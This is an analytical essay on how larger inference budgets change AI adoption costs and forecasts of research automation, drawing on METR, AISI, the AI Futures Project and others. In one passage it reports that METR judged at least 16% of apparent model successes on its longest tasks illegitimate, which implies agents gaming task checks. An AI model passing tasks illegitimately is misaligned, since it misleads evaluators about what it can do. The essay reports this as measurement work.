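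### Cheap agents and slow organisations

Agents may well spread quickly once they become reliable. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task once models fully meet the standard for it, as happened with Epoch AI's charts. Adoption could then rise much more suddenly than models' scores do.

Falling checking costs could add to this. For the $240 task, checking costs $40 and each undetected error costs $2,400. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time costs about $45 on top of its compute if someone checks every result. Checking only one in ten saves $36 but misses most errors, which brings the total to about $48. At 99.5% success, checking one in ten brings the total down to $15. The improvement from 98% to 99.5% is therefore worth about $30 a task, compared with only $3.60 under the basic rule. Firms may have good reason to buy a lot of extra inference for the last few points of reliability.

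In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, organisations still mostly use simple statistical models, decades after researchers invented better methods. One reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed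 doctors with false alarms.

However, the sepsis tool failed because it performed poorly, and hospitals had adopted it anyway. The results from freelance projects and Epoch AI are limited as evidence about organisations for the same reason, since the models' work wasn't good enough. Epoch AI was keen to automate its work and could give the models whatever access they needed, but their output still fell short. Poor quality is currently enough to explain why firms haven't handed over most of these tasks. The evidence for the organisational argument would be clearer if agents met the standard and firms still didn't use them.

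I expect both sides to be right about different work. A small team that controls its own process, as Epoch AI does, can hand chart-making to an agent as soon as the agent's charts are good enough. A hospital or a bank has to get approval from people who gain little if the agent succeeds and take the blame if it fails.

### Obstacles that more compute can't remove

Extra inference can remove some errors, such as a badly formatted page that an agent would notice if it looked. It can also speed up human checking, for example by having the agent run tests and list its sources, but this saves time only if the person can rely on that evidence. The AI judge's leniency is a reason for caution about handing the decision to an AI.

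More tokens can't give an agent access to information it isn't allowed to see. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. They also put the full background into each prompt. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out more for itself, GPT-5 did worse. An agent with a larger budget can search the firm's files for missing background, but it can't find there what a colleague knows and never wrote down.

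Buying more inference also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. If the law requires a licensed engineer to review a design, the firm has to pay for that review however reliable the agent is. A firm can sometimes insure itself or get the supplier to accept part of the risk. Both depend on contracts and a record of how often the agent fails, which takes time to build.

Setting up an agent also has a fixed cost. Suppose connecting it to a firm's systems, training staff and changing procedures costs $50,000. With the $7 budget, the agent saves $73 on each $240 task, so the firm recovers the setup cost after about 685 tasks. With the $22 budget, it saves $106 per task and the firm recovers the cost after about 470. A larger inference budget can therefore make adoption worthwhile for firms with fewer tasks.

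Buying more inference doesn't shorten delays outside the agent's task. If a report takes two days to write and then waits eight days for approval, an agent that writes it in an hour reduces the total from ten days to just over eight. To gain more, the firm has to change who approves reports and when, and it may have to do so while the old process is still running.

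## What inference scaling does to timeline forecasts

Larger token budgets let agents reach a given ability sooner, but how much sooner depends on whether budgets rise once or keep rising. Published forecasts mostly can't separate these cases because they project ability from training compute and better software. Inference spending affects them only through the test scores, staff surveys or revenue figures they start from. In the most recent forecasts, inference matters most inside AI companies, where agents speed up the research that produces the next model.

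### Converting a larger budget into months

To express a budget gain in months, a forecaster counts how many doublings of the time horizon it equals and multiplies by the doubling time. On AISI's short cyber exercises, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens took the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, and horizons at the small budget doubled every 4.7 months, so

log₂(14/2) = 2.8 doublings

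2.8 × 4.7 months = 13 months

A forecaster who knew only the small-budget results would have expected 14-hour horizons to arrive 13 months later than they did. But this correction applies only once. If evaluators give every later model 50 million tokens and each model's horizon increases by the same factor of seven, horizons at both budgets grow at the same rate and the large-budget results stay 13 months ahead.

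The lead grows if budgets keep growing. A 20-fold increase in tokens produced a sevenfold increase in the horizon, so the horizon rose roughly as the 0.65th power of the budget (log 7/log 20). If that relation held and budgets tripled every year, horizons would gain one doubling a year on top of the usual 2.6, and the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 3.4. Once budgets stopped growing, the doubling time would return to 4.7 months, though agents would keep the lead they had gained.

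The lead also grows if newer models gain more from the same large budget. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the small budget. At that rate, the lead would grow from 13 months to 20 after another year. AISI's rounded examples suggest a much smaller effect. Between an earlier leading model and the best current ones, the horizon tripled at the small budget and grew 3.5-fold at the large one, so the large-budget trend was only about 14% steeper. The lead would then reach 15 months after a year. The 60% figure is probably the better estimate because AISI fitted it to more models, but the difference shows how much the result depends on a few models.

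### Why the 13 months don't carry over to other work

Large inference budgets are unusually useful in cyber exercises because an agent can run an attack, see whether it worked and try another. AISI suspects that gains are weaker where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. Larger budgets produced almost no improvement on medical conversations.

The same conversion gives a far smaller number on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a broad range of abilities. The extra compute behind GPT-5.5 Pro added 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI doesn't publish how much more compute the Pro version uses, and the increase may be far less than 20-fold. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a large budget is worth a year of progress in general.

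Subtracting 13 months from a forecast that already uses large inference budgets would also be a mistake, and most forecasts based on METR's time horizons do.

### METR's current trend

METR estimates a doubling time of about 129 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For 2019 to 2025 as a whole, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days.

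The choice of trend shifts the forecast by eight months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so a working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away. The best agents would reach it in June 2027 if the horizon doubles every 129 days, or in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days.

Token budgets vary across the models in this trend. Kwa and colleagues gave the models in the original study a generous token limit, and METR still checks whether each model's limit was high enough. The trend therefore probably already includes much of the gain from larger budgets. If METR's limits were still low enough to halve every model's horizon, raising them would bring each forecast date forward by about four months.

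Other errors could be just as large. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on the longest tasks and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. The fit also omits most models released since the spring.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

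### Compute in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has modeled how AI could speed up AI research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts ability from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency rises fourfold if better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a quarter of the training compute.

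In the model, researchers use compute and labour to run experiments, which improve the software. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which produces more capable AI that takes over more of the research. The forecasters track two milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which is also as good as the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

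To date the automated coder, the group at first extrapolated METR's time horizons. In August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it added two alternatives: revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift − 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. That requires

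log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 4.2 doublings

or about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

Inference spending affects these starting figures. METR's horizons depend on its token limits, and uplift depends on how much engineers spend on agents. If higher spending on agents raised a company's uplift from 2 to 3, uplift − 1 would double and the automated coder would arrive five months earlier. The company could repeat that gain only by increasing its spending again.

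The group's definition allows automated coders to use 5% of the company's compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate 5% would be about $2 billion a year. If that replaced 2,000 engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $500 per hour of human work, about four times the $120 in METR's comparisons. An AI company could therefore reach this milestone before the cost date for most other employers.

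The model has no separate setting for how much a larger token budget raises ability on a task. The forecasters acknowledge a related problem in their August update, calling the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

### The November 2026 update

The group's forecasts moved sharply after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

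| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

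The update is unanimous that this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher was 2031.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data about one company, including staff estimates of their own productivity. The 1.7-fold figure also combines the effects of better models and more agents. Anthropic roughly tripled its quarterly spending on computing between the first and third quarters of 2026. If some of the acceleration came from giving each researcher more agents, that part can grow only as long as Anthropic keeps adding chips for them. Lifland and colleagues don't separate the two effects, so their extrapolations may treat a partly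 one-off gain as a lasting trend. But if the agents produce better software, even a one-off increase in their number has cumulative effects.

### A forecast from research and training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the compute that developers use for training and experiments. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that better methods come from experiments. Their model gives

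horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + (λ/β) × experiment compute growth)

Here γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β measures how much methods improve with more experiments. With rough values of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute when both kinds of compute grow together. Halving compute growth would therefore halve horizon growth.

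They checked the link between training compute and the horizon on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at several sizes. The relationship was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They then applied OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

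Whitfill and colleagues left inference compute out of their figures, which can make their predicted delay too long or too short. If larger token budgets caused some of the past growth in horizons, they attribute that growth to training and experiments instead. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, and 0.4 of those doublings came from larger token budgets. If growth in research and training compute then halved while token budgets kept growing as before, horizons would still double about 1.06 times a year. The model would predict 0.86, so a milestone four doublings away would arrive in 3.8 years instead of the predicted 4.7. If token budgets stopped growing as well, the milestone would take about 6.1 years.

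*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, divides compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says the model draws on scaling laws for both. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put general human-level AI in 2034. That is later than the November forecasts, but the difference doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because the two groups also make different assumptions about how much training human-level AI requires and how quickly AI research speeds up.

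### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

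The estimate is low because research continues during the delay. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software. If it starts training in January, it can use six weeks of software improvements that it would not have had in November. It mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, as an illustration, the new model would have made research 5–7% faster, going without it for 42 days would push later dates back by 2 to 3 days.

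Inside the company, researchers can still run as many copies of the existing model as their chips allow, so the delay has little effect on the feedback loop that drives the forecast.

Restricting the use of new models has a larger effect. Amodei also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if companies always followed such a rule, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

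In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid self-improvement they expect, by about a year. Such a cap would reduce both experiments and the number of agents doing research. These estimates all come from closely related models, so they would all be wrong if research depended much more on new training runs than the forecasters assume.

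Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a company can lose a meaningful part of its lead over competitors even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time.

### Forecasts of use

Revenue is a more direct measure of AI use than forecasts of research automation, which don't predict when ordinary organisations will use agents widely. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. With threefold annual growth it would get there in late 2033, and with twofold growth in 2038. The group gives this method some weight but notes that such rapid growth eventually slowed in all earlier technology industries.

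Inference scaling makes revenue harder to interpret. If customers pay for ten times as many tokens on each task, revenue can rise tenfold without agents doing any more tasks. The August update acknowledges that its revenue method ignores changes in the share of compute that companies use for inference and in their profit margins.

Evidence from real work suggests a longer wait than METR's trend does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 129 days, closing a gap that large would take 21 to 23 months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the wait could be longer. However, the companies' tasks differ from METR's, and the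 METR horizons are extrapolated rather than measured directly on the same models.

Some surveys seem to point to much later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for automating all human occupations was 2116. Both questions concerned what machines could do, not when they would be adopted, so the 69-year difference is mainly evidence that the wording strongly affects the answers.

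### The case that every date comes forward

In the optimistic argument, larger inference budgets let agents do a task earlier, falling prices then make it affordable, and organisations use agents for it once they are cheap and reliable. Tillman supports the first step, arguing that models able to work well beyond their training budgets probably bring the most impressive capabilities sooner.

The step from capability to affordability depends on what training would have achieved in the same time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, gives a rule of thumb:

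effective orders of magnitude = training orders of magnitude + 0.7 × inference orders of magnitude

Under this rule, ten times more inference improves capability about as much as five times more training compute. At the growth rate of 2020 to 2024, developers would take a year to increase training compute that much. The extra inference therefore makes an ability available a year earlier, at up to ten times the running cost. If the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold a year, the task becomes affordable a year later, which is no sooner than training alone would have made it affordable.

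If prices fall 50-fold a year, the wait is seven months and the cost date comes five months earlier. If they fall fivefold a year, the wait is 17 months and the larger training run arrives first. The best-supported estimates are that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and at those rates extra inference does little to bring the cost date forward by this route.

The best reply is that training and inference affect each other. Developers can train new models on the results of expensive runs, and early revenue can pay for more chips. Either could bring forward the date when agents become affordable, even if prices fell only fivefold a year. Running agents could also delay that date if it uses chips that would otherwise have trained the next model. Even once agents are affordable, organisations still have to check and approve them before using them widely.

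### The case for early demonstrations and later use

Ord expects a longer gap between what AI companies can demonstrate and what most people can afford. He claims that gains from pretraining have slowed, so new abilities come mainly from scaling up inference. Each task then needs more compute, and the first systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do.

The first human-level systems would also be scarce. Ord cites Amodei's 2024 estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. Heavier inference on each task would reduce that number in proportion, so a developer could not immediately put the system into millions of jobs and use the profits to rent chips for more copies. Ord therefore expects the first human-level systems to have less impact than if training alone had produced them. Safety researchers could study the systems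 and governments could see them demonstrated before they had much effect.

The claim about pretraining describes late 2024 better than 2026. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a chart from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which pretraining results improved much faster over the past year or so. Cost is also less of an obstacle than Ord feared for self-contained software tasks, where agents cost only a few per cent as much as people. His argument is stronger for open-ended problems, where agents lose their cost advantage as budgets grow.

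Ord notes that his conclusion would be weaker if developers distilled expensive runs into the next model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind trained its network to predict the moves the search selected. The improved network then guided a better search, and the process repeated. If this works as well for general research and office work, users will pay for much less of the extra inference, and the gap between demonstration and use will shrink.

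The effect on timelines also depends on what training alone would have achieved. If training would have produced the same ability cheaply a year or two later, inference scaling only makes it available sooner at a higher price. If training had stalled, the ability might not have appeared for many years, so even an expensive version would bring wide use closer.

### The case that AI companies are the users who matter

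On a third view, the best agents may be too expensive for most employers, but AI companies will use them anyway because a few months' lead in research can be worth more to them than the agents cost. Faster research would produce better and cheaper models, bringing forward the date when agents are cheap enough for everyone else. Inference scaling would therefore speed up adoption even at firms that never buy the expensive agents.

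Anthropic's apparent twofold acceleration is the strongest evidence for this, although the figure is very uncertain (METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times). The main objection is that research also needs compute for experiments, which agents can't replace. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only limit on finding better methods. Under that assumption, adding agents doesn't speed up progress, and using chips to run agents instead of experiments slows it.

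Their appendix considers a less extreme case:

research input = (experiment compute)^0.33 × labour^0.67

With these exponents, which were estimated for OpenAI, ten times more labour and the same experiment compute would raise research input 4.7-fold, so expensive agents could be well worth buying. The formula probably overstates the effect of very large amounts of labour, because it assumes more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project expects automating more coding to help less and less as experiment compute runs short.

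Progress may then depend on how well agents choose experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. More tokens may help an agent examine an idea more thoroughly, but nobody has shown that they reliably lead to better ideas.

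If only training had scaled, AI companies would still have had coding assistants that improved over time. The assistants would have been worse at long tasks, but the companies could have used more chips for experiments. Whether research would have been slower overall depends on how far labour can replace experiments, and the two models differ on this.

### Why nobody has observed training growth alone

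No study compares actual AI progress with what would have happened if developers had increased training compute but left inference per task unchanged. All the leading developers adopted reasoning models within about a year of each other, so there is no comparison group. They also changed much else about their systems at the same time.

Experiments that vary the token budget don't fill this gap. AISI can run one model with 2.5 million tokens and then with 50 million, but the model's developer trained it expecting it to reason at length. A developer that expected users to allow only short answers would probably have trained a different model, so the small-budget result doesn't show what training alone would have produced.

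Training and inference compute also affect each other's supply. Revenue from reasoning models pays for later training runs, and the same chips can often do either job. A developer could better estimate the effect of long reasoning by starting two lines of models from the same base, giving both the same total compute, and allowing only one to use long reasoning, either in training or in research. To show an effect on timelines, it would have to continue both lines for several generations, which would mean paying for a second series of leading models that it expected to be worse.
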